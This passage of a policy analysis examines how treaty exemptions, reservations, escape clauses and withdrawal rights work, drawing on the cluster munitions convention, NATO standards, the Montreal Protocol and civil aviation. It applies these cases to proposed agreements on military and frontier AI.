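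Article 1 of the convention also forbids parties to help anyone else use, make, store or transfer cluster munitions. But Article 21(3) says that, "notwithstanding" Article 1, parties "may engage in military cooperation and operations" with states outside the convention that might do these things. *Interoperability and National Legislation*, a 2012 paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that a limited number of states considered this clause critical to their joining.

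Under Article 21(4), a party may not itself develop, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions, even in a joint operation. It also may not "expressly request" their use when the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control". Other parts of Article 21 require parties to encourage other states to join the convention, tell them about its obligations, and make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using the weapons.

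Suppose a party's infantry come under fire and their officer radios for American air support. If the officer asks only for help and the pilot chooses cluster bombs, Article 21 protects the officer. If the officer asks for cluster bombs by name but the pilot makes the final choice, paragraph 4 does not clearly forbid the request, because the choice was not exclusively the officer's. The ICRC nevertheless considers specifically requesting the weapons inconsistent with the convention.

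### Does a joint operation excuse assistance?

The broad reading of Article 21 relies on the word "notwithstanding". Dutch ministers told their parliament in 2010 that paragraph 3 is an exception to Article 1, and paragraph 4 an exception to paragraph 3. Canada argued in 2011 that paragraph 4 "fully delineates" what is forbidden in joint operations. Help with planning is not on that list, so on this view it is allowed.

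Supporters of the narrow reading reply that taking part in an operation is different from helping with a forbidden act. Human Rights Watch (2010) argues that excusing assistance would contradict the convention's purpose of ending the suffering that cluster munitions cause. A party would also find it hard to discourage an ally from using the weapons while helping to plan their use. In a statement for the Cluster Munition Coalition, Human Rights Watch (2024) listed acts that it considers forbidden even in joint operations, including transporting an ally's cluster munitions, training others to use them and agreeing to rules of engagement that allow them.

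Both readings have some support in the text. The word "notwithstanding" would have very little effect if Article 1 applied in full, but paragraph 3 mentions only cooperation and operations, not assistance with a particular attack.

The Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011) counted 17 states that basically supported the narrow reading, eight with ambiguous views and three that disagreed. Only four of the 17 (Hungary, Iceland, Norway and Slovenia) were in NATO, and the three that disagreed (Australia, Britain and Canada) often fight alongside the United States. The count is therefore a better guide to opinion among the treaty's members than to what happens in joint operations.

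The United States, which is not a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, tried to influence how Article 21 was interpreted. In a leaked cable from December 2008, the State Department told Afghanistan that it read the article as covering the transit, storage and even use of cluster munitions on a party's territory.

The disagreement also affects what parties will say in public. In 2015 they condemned "any use of cluster munitions by any actor". Australia, Britain, Canada and Lithuania objected that such an absolute condemnation was incompatible with Article 21, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). But the action plan from the same conference, quoted by the disarmament group Article 36, calls on parties to condemn documented use "in conformity with Article 21". Article 21 both permits cooperation and requires parties to discourage use, and each side was citing a different provision.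 The argument continues in Britain. In a June 2025 exchange published in Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention*, a parliamentarian asked whether the government was certain that its reading would survive a legal challenge.

### Four national laws

In practice, soldiers follow their own country's law, and these laws differ more than the treaty's single text would suggest.

Canada's 2014 law on cluster munitions is among the most permissive. In a joint operation, a Canadian officer may direct or authorise an activity that might involve an ally's use of these weapons, and may even ask for their use if the choice is not exclusively Canada's. An earlier draft would also have let Canadians serving with an ally's forces use the weapons themselves, but members of parliament removed that provision. Earl Turcotte, the diplomat who had led Canada's negotiators, resigned in 2011 over the government's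 plans for the law.

Australia's 2012 law protects its troops in joint operations unless they do something listed in paragraph 4. While parliament was considering the bill, the defence department explained that Australians could help plan an operation that might involve a cluster munition attack and supply intelligence or logistics for it. The law also lets visiting forces from states outside the convention keep cluster munitions in Australia.

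New Zealand is stricter. Its soldiers commit no offence "merely by engaging" in operations with a state outside the treaty, but the ICRC reads the law as still criminalising more direct and substantial help. Ireland's law exempts acts done in planning or conducting joint operations, but the Irish government has explained that the exemption is meant only for help that is unintended or only remotely connected to a forbidden act.

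Suppose officers from Canada, Australia and New Zealand work in an American headquarters that is preparing an attack with cluster munitions. The Canadian could authorise it and the Australian could supply the intelligence, but the New Zealander could be prosecuted at home for doing either. An American commander who knew only that all three countries had banned the weapon would not know which of them to ask.

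### American shells in Germany

Article 21 is harder to apply to storage and transport, because a state can host an ally's weapons without taking part in any operation. At least 35 parties regard the transit and foreign stockpiling of cluster munitions as banned, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The United States removed its stocks from Norway and Britain soon after the convention took effect.

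German law forbids anyone to move cluster munitions into, out of or through the country, and campaigners long counted Germany among the states that reject transit. In July 2024 a German broadcaster reported that American cluster shells had been stored at a US base in Miesau. A US Army spokesperson confirmed the shells had travelled from there across Germany and Poland to Ukraine. Germany's defence minister and other officials said they could not confirm that the weapons had been in the country. Campaigners stopped listing Germany among the states that reject transit.

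If the officials really did not know, Germany had no way to apply its own ban to an ally's base. If they knew and preferred not to say, Germany put the alliance ahead of the ban without anyone having to invoke Article 21. Handicap International (2026) reports that the US State Department told Congress in August 2026 of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, so the question could come up again.

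The AI counterpart of the Miesau depot might be a data centre. An ally could run its targeting model on servers in a state that bans autonomous targeting, and the host state would have even less to see than it does with a store of shells.

### How a NATO ally adopts part of a standard

NATO calls its standardisation agreements STANAGs. Each one records the allies' agreement to implement a standard, such as a radio format or the dimensions of a cartridge, "in whole or in part, with or without reservation". Under a directive by NATO (2022), an ally can respond to a new agreement in six ways:

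| Response | What the ally intends to apply | Does it count towards issuing the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | All of it, on a stated schedule | Yes |
| The same, with reservations | All but the parts it names, on a stated schedule | Yes |
| Ratifying, future implementation | All of it, with no date | Yes |
| The same, with reservations | All but the parts it names, with no date | Yes |
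| Not ratifying | None of it | No |
| Not participating | None of it | No |

Suppose the responsible committee decides that a standard needs 16 ratifications. Six allies ratify all of it and give dates, five ratify with reservations, and five ratify without giving a date. NATO can then issue the standard, although only six allies have promised to apply all of it by a known date.

These reservations are looser than treaty reservations. An ally can change its response at any time, whereas a party to a treaty generally cannot add a reservation after joining. An ally can stop NATO from issuing a standard by objecting, but the objection is to the standard, not to another ally's reservation. But the directive asks allies to explain their reservations and review them periodically, and NATO must take them into account when it reviews the standard, which it does at least every five years. A reservation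 can therefore lead to a better standard, which rarely happens with a treaty.

Myriounis (2018), in *Monitoring STANAG Implementation*, describes how Greece chooses its response. Officials first ask whether Greece has the capability concerned, and then whether it needs to work with allies in that area. They then examine obstacles such as cost, training, national law and intellectual property. If they can solve only some of these, Greece ratifies with reservations. Most of the listed obstacles are practical, so a reservation may mean only that, for example, a navy cannot yet afford a new radio.

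Allies enter their own responses in a NATO database. NATO (2020) listed how many of its about 30 members had reported implementing each of 11 joint publications, on subjects such as intelligence and protecting troops. The numbers ranged from five to 14 and averaged between nine and ten. Some allies may have applied a publication without reporting it, but an ally planning a joint operation could not tell that from the database. NATO also lacks a common tool for measuring interoperability, according to *Measuring Interoperability within NATO*.

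### Shells that fit but may not be fired

The war in Ukraine tested one of these standards. The allies sent several kinds of 155 mm gun, along with shells, fuzes and propellant charges from many countries. Ukrainian gunners sent photographs of the parts to NATO headquarters and asked which combinations they could safely fire. A NATO official said that standardisation had been "good on paper but not so good in the field", according to Euromaidan Press (2024).

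Admiral Rob Bauer, then head of NATO's military committee, told Siebold of Reuters in October 2023 that 14 allies had reserved the right to deviate from the 155 mm standard, which produced 14 types of ammunition. Bauer blamed governments for protecting their arms makers, which he compared to printer manufacturers that earn their money from the ink.

Allies also do not trust one another's tests. European Security & Defence's *The NATO Ammunition Interchangeability Challenge in the Land Domain* (2026) explains that each country tests only the combinations it buys, and many repeat tests an ally has already done. A NATO study of just five producing countries found more than 60,000 possible combinations. Allies can look up each other's results in a shared document, but the edition in use when the article was written had no data on systems fielded after the mid-1990s.

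NATO's system for rifle ammunition works much better. Its test centres in Britain and the United States follow the same manual. A design that passes gets a NATO number and a symbol on the crate, and the manufacturer submits a new sample every year or when production resumes. A soldier can rely on the symbol without knowing another country's procedures.

Legal or administrative rules can make even good ammunition unusable. Nielsen reports in European Security & Defence that researchers surveyed three of NATO's eight multinational battlegroups in early 2023 and found that the main obstacle to sharing ammunition was procedural. Some soldiers wrongly thought that national rules forbade them to share. More senior staff often assumed, almost always wrongly, that the restrictions would lapse in wartime. Since both groups misunderstood their own governments' rules, they would probably understand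 an ally's no better.

Some allies are now trying to remove the differences. In July 2026 nine of them agreed to develop a prototype for a fully interchangeable 155 mm round (NATO, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany were not among the nine.

### NATO's principles for AI

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use for military AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of the six requires a person to approve each target, so allies that require this and allies that do not can both say they follow the principles.

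Certification could make the principles more precise. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) reports that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began writing a standard in February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year. The standard was meant to help companies and institutions check that new AI projects comply with international law and NATO's values. But under NATO's plan for the board, the standard applies to the alliance's own bodies "once issued", while individual allies "may choose" to use its toolkits (NATO). An ally could therefore bring an uncertified targeting system to a NATO operation even after the standard is complete.

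The allies have also moved closer together on the AI systems they use than on the rules for using them. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational headquarters. Maven is an American system that uses AI to combine battlefield data and help find targets. Less than a year later, Britain and France endorsed the third REAIM document on military AI, but the United States did not.

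Allies can also disagree about what data to share. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on the boats were illegal. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, denied the report. The dispute was not about AI, but the same concern would arise if an ally's data went into a system that chose targets by itself.

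### A target list from an ally

Suppose two allies are fighting together. State A requires an officer to approve each target, while State B lets its AI system choose targets without approval. State B's system searches an area with 50 enemy rocket launchers and 950 civilian lorries, then sends State A's artillery a list of targets.

The system gives each vehicle a score and lists those above a confidence threshold. At State B's setting, it finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly lists 2% of the lorries, which gives 64 targets: 45 launchers and 19 lorries. With a higher threshold, it might find 80% of the launchers and wrongly list only 0.2% of the lorries. The list would then have 42 targets, about two of them lorries. State A's officer cannot tell from the coordinates alone which threshold was used.

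The error rates are not enough either. If the enemy has moved most of its launchers away, leaving only ten among 990 lorries, the first setting produces 29 targets, and about 20 of them, more than two thirds, are lorries, even though the system is working as well as before.

To keep its own rule, State A needs to know several things:

| What State A needs to know | Why |
|---|---|
| The test records, including terrain, enemy decoys and software version | Results from a desert, or from last year's version, may not apply |
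| The confidence threshold and who last changed it | A lower threshold can add many civilian vehicles |
| Who approved each target, if anyone, and what that person checked | Someone who only forwarded the list has not approved the targets |
| The images or signals behind each target, and their age | A launcher may have left, or civilians may have arrived |
| Whether State A's own data helped to produce the list | Checking a target against the same drone footage is not an independent check |
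| What State B counts as a lawful target | The two states may have different legal duties |

State B may not be able to supply the first item. It exempted its defence ministry from the invented testing rule, so it might have no test records to share.

State A also needs time to check the targets. An officer who spends ten minutes on each of the 64 targets will need nearly 11 hours. If the artillery must fire within an hour, the officer has less than a minute for each one. State A would then formally follow its rule, but State B's system would make most of the decisions. The officer could instead approve the six targets there is time to check and refuse the rest, much as national contingents in Afghanistan refused tasks outside their caveats.

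Conversely, if State A's drones send data to State B's system, State A may be helping with strikes that its own rule would forbid. Article 21 left this question of assistance open. An AI agreement could answer it by stating whether an ally with a human approval rule may supply data, help with planning or ask for a strike when it knows that no human will approve the target.

### A common minimum or disclosure?

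One solution is a minimum rule for every ally, such as requiring a named person to approve each target. Commanders could then pass targets between contingents without studying several national policies, and State A would face less pressure to hurry its checks. The rifle cartridge shows how useful a shared test can be. But NATO decides by consensus among 32 countries, and the United States opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons, so the allies might agree only on a phrase such as "appropriate human involvement", which State B could claim it already satisfies.

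The other solution is for allies to disclose their differences and keep their own rules. They could start without agreeing on the right rule, and nobody would have to weaken a strict one. But the strict ally would do most of the work, because it has to read the disclosures and make up for what is missing. Secrecy is also a problem, since allies are already reluctant to share data on how lethal their shells are, and the weaknesses of a targeting system would be at least as sensitive. The artillery records show that disclosures must also be current and reach the people who need them. Allies had declared their deviations from the standard, but Ukrainian gunners still had to send photographs.

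Allies can combine the two approaches by setting a minimum for what they disclose. NATO does something similar with its information systems. A NATO standards profile reproduced by StratML makes standards mandatory for jointly funded systems, and participating nations agree to use them where national systems connect. Nations have more freedom in how they run their own systems.

Allies sharing a target list could, at a minimum, attach a short record to each target with the threshold, the software version, the age of the evidence, a reference to the test results and the name of the person who approved the target. State B could keep its rule and enter "none" for the approver. State A could set its own systems to hold any such target until one of its officers had reviewed it. This would not give the officer more time, but it would prevent a target that nobody had approved from being mistaken for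 an approved one.

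## Would states join without exemptions?

Many states would join a demanding AI agreement that allowed no exemptions, but the great military powers are harder to predict. Most of the world joined the landmine convention, which forbids reservations, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Russia and the United States did join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars reservations to its articles, although Congress then gave the United States an exception of its own.

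### The case for an escape

A government that signs an AI agreement in 2027 cannot know what its rivals will be building in 2032. It may expect the agreement's rules to be acceptable in most years but dangerous in a few. If it cannot suspend the rules in those few years, it may refuse to sign or insist on weaker ones.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. They define an escape clause as a provision that lets a country suspend its commitments without violating or ending the agreement. In the model, two countries first bargain over the penalty for using the clause, then set their trade barriers in each of a series of periods. Each period, an unforeseen shock, such as a surge of imports, changes how hard domestic firms press for protection. A government under severe pressure can protect the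 industry, accept the penalty and return to cooperation in the next period. Its partner does not retaliate, because it may want to use the clause later.

The clause also makes an agreement easier to reach. If the terms will last indefinitely, each side has a reason to hold out for better ones. A government that can occasionally escape a bad term loses less by accepting it.

Some evidence for this comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members may put extra "antidumping" duties on imports they judge unfairly cheap. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, found that states with the domestic laws needed to use this exception were more likely to join the WTO. These states also accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs. The study corrects for the greater likelihood that states already preparing to join will adopt such laws.

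### Why an escape has to cost something

Governments will use an escape clause all the time if it carries no penalty, but a government in a crisis will abandon the whole agreement if the penalty is too high. Suppose staying in an agreement is worth 10 units of future benefits to a state. The table shows the state's best choice in three kinds of year, depending on the penalty for using the clause.

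| Kind of year | Gain from ignoring the rule | Escape costs 1 | Escape costs 5 | Escape costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | Escapes | Complies | Complies |
| Tense | 8 | Escapes | Escapes | Complies |
| Crisis | 15 | Escapes | Escapes | Leaves for good |

If the state must give up 12 units to use the escape in a crisis, its net gain is only 3 units. It also keeps its future benefit of 10, for a total of 13. Leaving would gain it 15, so it leaves. If it must give up only 5 units, it stays in the agreement every year and complies in ordinary years.

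Trade rules give some support to the idea that countries use an exemption less when using it is more burdensome. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments used this clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used the less burdensome antidumping clause more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. Negotiators later decided that the main clause had become too burdensome, and removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of its use.

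A blanket defence exclusion places no burden on the state that uses it, so in this model a state would use it even in ordinary years. The theory therefore supports temporary escapes that burden the state using them, and gives little support to the permanent military exclusions in most AI agreements. The 90-day waiver from the hypothetical testing rule is closer to what the theory supports, because the state has to notify other governments. The drafters could increase the burden by making the ministry test the system later in front of foreign observers.

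Arms control is a harder case for the theory. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and most of the Cold War agreements on nuclear missiles had no clause allowing temporary suspension. They suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in this field, partly because the military often helps negotiate the terms. Another possible reason is that a lapse is harder to undo. A government that raises a tariff in a bad year can lower it afterwards, but a missile built in that year still exists. An AI model trained above an agreed limit would be more like the missile. A skipped safety test is easier to repair, provided nothing goes wrong before the ministry carries it out.

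### Four members or eight?

Suppose a rule without exemptions cuts risk by 10 units in each member state, and four states join. A version with a defence exemption cuts only 6 units in each, because it doesn't cover military risk, but eight states join.

| Version | Members | Cut per member | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Defence exemption | 8 | 6 | 48 |

With the exemption, the four original members together cut 16 fewer units, but the new members cut 24. The agreement needs at least seven members to cut more than the 40 units achieved under the stricter rule, since six would cut only 36.

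*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives a reason to doubt the figure of 48. Other scholars had found that states mostly comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them, but the paper points out that governments can choose treaties that require little change. It compares this finding to that of a school official who counts wrong notes at concerts and concludes that cutting rehearsals did no harm, when the orchestras may have switched to easier music. The more important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The SALT II agreement on nuclear arms, for example, reduced some launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

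If each of the four new members would have made five of its six units of cuts anyway, admitting them with the exemption adds only 4 units. The version with eight members then achieves 28 units, well below the stricter rule's 40, even if all eight comply fully.

The figure of 40 is unreliable too, because states are also more tempted to break deeper agreements. In a tariff example by Downs and colleagues, two periods of punishment are enough to enforce a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot enforce one much above 37 per cent. The four members of a strict AI rule might stay in it but break it if enforcement is weak.

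### When one military causes most of the risk

Now suppose that military AI in State M, one of the four original members, causes most of the risk. Without exemptions, the rule would cut M's military risk by 100 units instead of 4. The total reduction would then be 136 units, with 106 from M and 10 from each of the other three. With the exemption, the total is still only 48, so doubling the membership does not come close to making up for the loss.

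This holds only if M would have joined the stricter rule. If M would have stayed out, the other three members cut only 30 units, and the exemption is the better choice again. If drafters are unsure, the two versions have the same expected cut when M has about a 17 per cent chance of accepting the stricter rule, because 30 plus 17 per cent of 106 is roughly 48. If M's military is this dangerous, a one-in-five chance is enough to justify proposing the stricter rule first, as long as the other states' decisions do not depend on M's. The drafters could offer the exemption later if M refused, but M may guess this and wait.

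They could also ask M for less without exempting it. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) shows that the trade-off between having more members and requiring more of them comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If a reluctant state joins a group with a single pollution limit, the limit has to rise for everyone. If limits can differ, the other states can keep strict limits while the reluctant state accepts a looser one.

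Gilligan works through a case with five states. Without a treaty, four would emit 1 unit of pollution each and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four lowers the total to about 3.5. A treaty with all five lowers it to about 2.2, although the heavy polluter cuts its emissions by only a third. Three of the others make deeper cuts than they would have made without the heavy polluter, because they now get something in return.

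If State M had to make even a quarter of the full military cut, the total would rise by 25 units, from 48 to 73. This duty might cover only M's most dangerous military systems. But some rules cannot be divided this way. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, for example, loses most of its value if one nuclear power has a looser version.

The model also leaves out the temptation to stay outside a treaty and benefit from the others' cuts, because it assumes that a treaty starts only when every invited state accepts. In the example, the heavy polluter would be better off outside a treaty among the other four. A state with a powerful military might make the same calculation about shared AI safety standards.

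Drafters may have other ways to attract states besides exempting military AI. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues studied more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with specific obligations attracted fewer ratifications, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Offers of financial or technical help substantially increased membership, and dispute settlement procedures tended to increase it too. An AI agreement could therefore offer to help states that lack the staff or computers to run safety tests. The finding on monitoring may not apply to defence, since inspecting a weapons laboratory reveals far more than measuring pollution. Bernauer and colleagues also accept that governments may never finish treaties on the hardest problems, and a study of finished treaties would miss those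 cases.

The need for exemptions could also shrink over time. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups of states reach shallower trade deals at first because their preferences differ widely, but expect follow-up agreements to avoid this problem. If AI agreements develop similarly, drafters could give a defence exemption an end date and renegotiate when it expires.

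### Which states make reservations?

In a test on six core human rights treaties, Neumayer found that liberal democracies made more reservations than other states. This fits the view that reservations let careful governments join treaties they intend to keep. If reservations were mostly a way to evade duties, liberal democracies should have made fewer. The count also includes "understandings" and declarations, some of which only explain how a state reads a provision.

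*Reserving Rights* finds that neither a state's type of government nor its legal system fully explains the tendency to make reservations to the most demanding provisions. We would expect this if governments work out how much of a burden each duty will be. Much of that burden may be political. *‘Reserved Ratification’* (2020) finds that the reservations leaders use depend partly on the particular challenges ratification would create for them.

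Most of this evidence comes from human rights agreements, which are unusual. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos and Hong, 2012) compares a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and finds that the human rights agreements contain more reservations and are more likely to be imprecise. States that enter many reservations on family law might behave differently in a security agreement, where a rival can respond with reservations of its own.

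These studies also cannot show whether a state would have stayed out without its reservation. A government that would have joined anyway still has a reason to ask for one, because doing so has little downside. Governments' statements during negotiations are more direct evidence, but a government that wants a concession has a strong incentive to call it critical, as some did with the interoperability clause in the cluster munitions convention.

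### A right to leave instead

A right of withdrawal also protects a state against an uncertain future, and the state has to follow the whole rule until it leaves. With a defence exemption, a state with 20 AI systems a year, five of them military, would test 15 a year, or 150 over ten years. With no exemption but a right to leave, it would test all 20 and reach 150 after seven and a half years, so staying any longer would produce more tests over the decade. But the state will probably leave when it feels most threatened, and its civilian tests may then stop as well.

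A notice period reduces this danger. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes the theory that a long wait makes sudden, opportunistic exits less likely, which reassures the other members. The wait also gives the departing state time to change its mind. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and reversed the decision before its notice ran out, but announced its withdrawal again in 2003.

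*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train an AI model. The paper assumes that China and all NATO members sign but that some other state might still catch up. A party could leave only because of extraordinary events, and would have to give four months' notice. The treaty would last five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax the cap. If the parties could not agree on this, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

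The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Suppose an outsider with enough chips starts building on 1 March and a member gives notice the same day. The member is free of the cap on 1 July, about when the outsider's data centre opens. If the member discovers the project only on 1 May, it stays bound until September and the outsider has a two-month head start. Finke acknowledges that construction could become faster, which would call for a shorter notice period.

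Four months' notice is short for a treaty. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed 86 agreements, and four months falls at the 28th percentile of their notice periods. A short period protects a member from outsiders but gives the remaining members less time to persuade it to stay or to prepare for its exit.

If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. That treaty is a doubtful model. It did let parties leave, though only after about 14 years and with two years' notice. Downs and colleagues call it the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan built a cruiser 20 per cent larger than it had announced. A government that cannot leave a demanding treaty may break it in secret, which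 is worse for the other members than an open withdrawal.

### The American refusal in 2026

In February 2026, the United States refused to endorse the third REAIM document on military AI, though it could have ignored any part of it with only political consequences. It is therefore hard to say what exemption the document lacked, and the refusal fits poorly with the claim that states stay out because they lack exemptions.

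The United States had endorsed both earlier documents, so a change in American policy probably explains its refusal better than the wording does. An administration that would not accept Anthropic's limits on military use may object to outside limits in principle, and an exemption would not remove that objection. Weaker legal force was not enough to win American support either. The United States turned down a voluntary text nine months before it told the Geneva conference, in November, that it preferred voluntary norms for autonomous weapons.

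One refusal does not show whether states would join a binding treaty without exemptions. A government needs an exemption more when a rule can be enforced against it, but the United States also had little to gain from signing a document that bound nobody else. China did not endorse the document, so an American signature would not have obtained any promise from Washington's most important rival.

The understanding between Trump and Xi that November gives some support to this last explanation. According to the US Treasury secretary, the United States accepted a limit on military AI when China accepted the same one. The limit was vague enough to leave both governments considerable freedom to act, so their acceptance does not show that either would give up its exemptions. But it suggests that a military power may be more likely to join an agreement if a rival makes the same promise than if the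 text includes another exemption.

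## Do exemptions do less damage when others must approve them?

Two exemptions under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, cover the same pesticide. The first shrank almost to nothing while governments had to ask the other parties for approval every year. The second needs no approval, and use under it has fallen by only about a quarter since 2010. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two approaches, although approval was not the only difference between the exemptions.

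### Two exemptions for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that destroys ozone. Growers use it to kill pests in soil, and ports use it to fumigate cargo. Developed countries had to phase out its production and consumption by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, according to *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by the Montreal Protocol's expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP).

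The "critical use" exemption let a country continue a particular use after its deadline. In the United States, growers applied to the government by 15 September each year, as EPA's *Methyl Bromide* explains. The government then nominated a quantity for a named purpose, such as strawberry nurseries. It had to show that there was no feasible substitute, that existing stocks would not be enough, that it had minimised use and emissions, and that it was researching alternatives.

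A TEAP committee reviewed each nomination and could recommend all, part or none of the amount. The parties then decided at their annual meeting. A country that received an exemption had to account for the gas it bought, used and kept in stock.

One criterion for a critical use was that losing it would cause "significant market disruption", but the parties let the nominating government decide whether it would and did not ask TEAP to check.

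The other exemption covers quarantine and pre-shipment treatments as a class. Quarantine treatments stop pests from spreading to new areas. Pre-shipment treatments meet official requirements just before export, for example when an exporter fumigates nuts because the destination country demands it. Governments must report the tonnage each year, but they do not have to justify it or ask for renewal. According to UNEP's *Methyl bromide*, the parties excluded these uses from the controls in 1992 because they believed no alternatives existed for such a wide range of treatments.

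| Year | Critical uses approved (tonnes) | Quarantine and pre-shipment use reported (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | About 10,000 |
| 2010 | 3,867 | 10,956 |
| 2015 | 745 | 8,174 |
| 2020 | 89 | 9,540 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 8,003 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | Reporting incomplete |

The critical-use figures up to 2024 come from TEAP. The final critical-use figure and the quarantine figures from 2010 onwards come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). The 2005 quarantine figure is approximate because it relies on the Ozone Secretariat's (2023) description of use as fairly constant at around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than two decades.

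Between 2010 and 2024, approved critical uses fell by 99.9 per cent, while quarantine and pre-shipment use fell by 27 per cent. The last critical-use exemption was for a Canadian strawberry nursery in 2025. No country applied for one in 2026, according to TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026).

### Smaller requests, few refusals

Refusals account for little of the decline. For 2005, governments asked for 18,704 tonnes and the parties approved 86 per cent of that amount. For 2014, governments asked for only 484 tonnes and the parties approved all of it. The parties were stricter when developing countries reached their own deadline, approving 333 of the 505 tonnes those countries requested for 2015.

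The procedure itself probably encouraged governments to ask for less. They had to repeat their case each year and submit a plan for ending their critical uses, and reviewers compared each request with the last approved amount. Governments also risked refusal. Under a similar procedure for halons, a group of fire-extinguishing gases, the parties rejected the only two requests they received, and users have since relied on existing supplies.

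Annual approval could still become routine. Australia received approval for 28.98 tonnes every year from 2019 to 2023, and Canada for 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020. Canada's exemption lasted partly because Prince Edward Island, where the nursery is, did not allow the main chemical substitutes, in order to protect its groundwater. An outside reviewer could question that policy but not change it.

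### Was approval the cause?

Substitutes explain part of the difference between the two exemptions. TEAP reports that feasible alternatives exist for about 35 per cent of quarantine and pre-shipment uses. At 2024 levels, replacing them all would cut use by about 2,800 tonnes and leave 5,200. Even a strict annual review could therefore not have ended that exemption by now.

But the supply of substitutes depends partly on the exemption procedure. Countries that wanted a critical-use exemption had to support research into alternatives, while quarantine users had no such duty under the protocol. Exporters also cannot always switch on their own. India, for example, requires logs from Uruguay to be treated with methyl bromide before they are shipped.

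National rules can reduce an exempt use without international approval. New Zealand cut its quarantine and pre-shipment use of methyl bromide from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 6 tonnes in 2022, and reported 27 tonnes in 2024. It tightened its safety rules, which made methyl bromide more expensive to use, and exporters turned to other treatments such as removing bark from logs. Some of the use may only have moved abroad, since New Zealand also negotiated for some logs to be fumigated on arrival in India.

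The critical-use figures may also overstate the decline in methyl bromide use. American companies held 12,994 tonnes of it in 2004, and growers could draw on old stocks as approvals fell. Recent surveys have found unreported use in sectors with no exemption. A strict procedure may therefore have caused some use to go unrecorded in official figures.

Soil fumigation for nursery crops is a closer comparison, because countries treated the same kind of use differently. The United States is the only party that classes it as a quarantine use. Other countries treated it as a controlled use and phased it out through the critical-use procedure. Canada had to justify every tonne for its strawberry nursery, while American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes in 2009 without needing other parties' approval. That maximum was about a third of the amount approved for critical uses in the United States that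 year.

This is evidence that approval mattered, because it compares nurseries with nurseries, but it is limited to one unusual country. TEAP also has no accurate recent figure for American nursery use, which appears to have fallen. The case shows a weakness of class exemptions: a government may be able to avoid review by putting a use in the exempt class.

How a use is classified can even determine whether a country has broken the rules. Sri Lanka's first report for 2024, perhaps through an honest mistake, put its consumption above its limit of zero. It then corrected the report to show that the gas was for quarantine and pre-shipment, which made the same consumption lawful.

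### Differences in civil aviation

Civil aviation relies on notice instead of approval. Under Article 38 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, a state that departs from an international standard must immediately notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that adopts the standards. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that does not amend its own rules to match has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then informs the other states. The difference has no expiry date.

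Other states do have some power over the consequences. If a state certifies an airliner that falls short of an international airworthiness standard, Articles 39 and 40 require it to list the shortfall on or with the aircraft's certificate. The state can still decide for itself whether the aircraft flies at home, but the aircraft may not fly to another country without that country's permission.

Article 12 makes the international rules of the air binding over the high seas, with no differences allowed, because aircraft from many countries share airspace that belongs to none of them. If one country's pilots followed their own rules on who gives way, they could collide with other aircraft even if their country had notified ICAO.

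Article 38 works only if states know where their rules differ from the standards. ICAO has more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices and 193 member states, which makes over two million possible comparisons. Its safety audits have repeatedly found that many states lack an effective system for identifying and notifying differences. Auditors mainly check whether a state has such a system, so their findings are better evidence of how many states lack one than of how many differences go unreported. A state that has notified no differences may comply fully, or may never have compared its rules with the standards.

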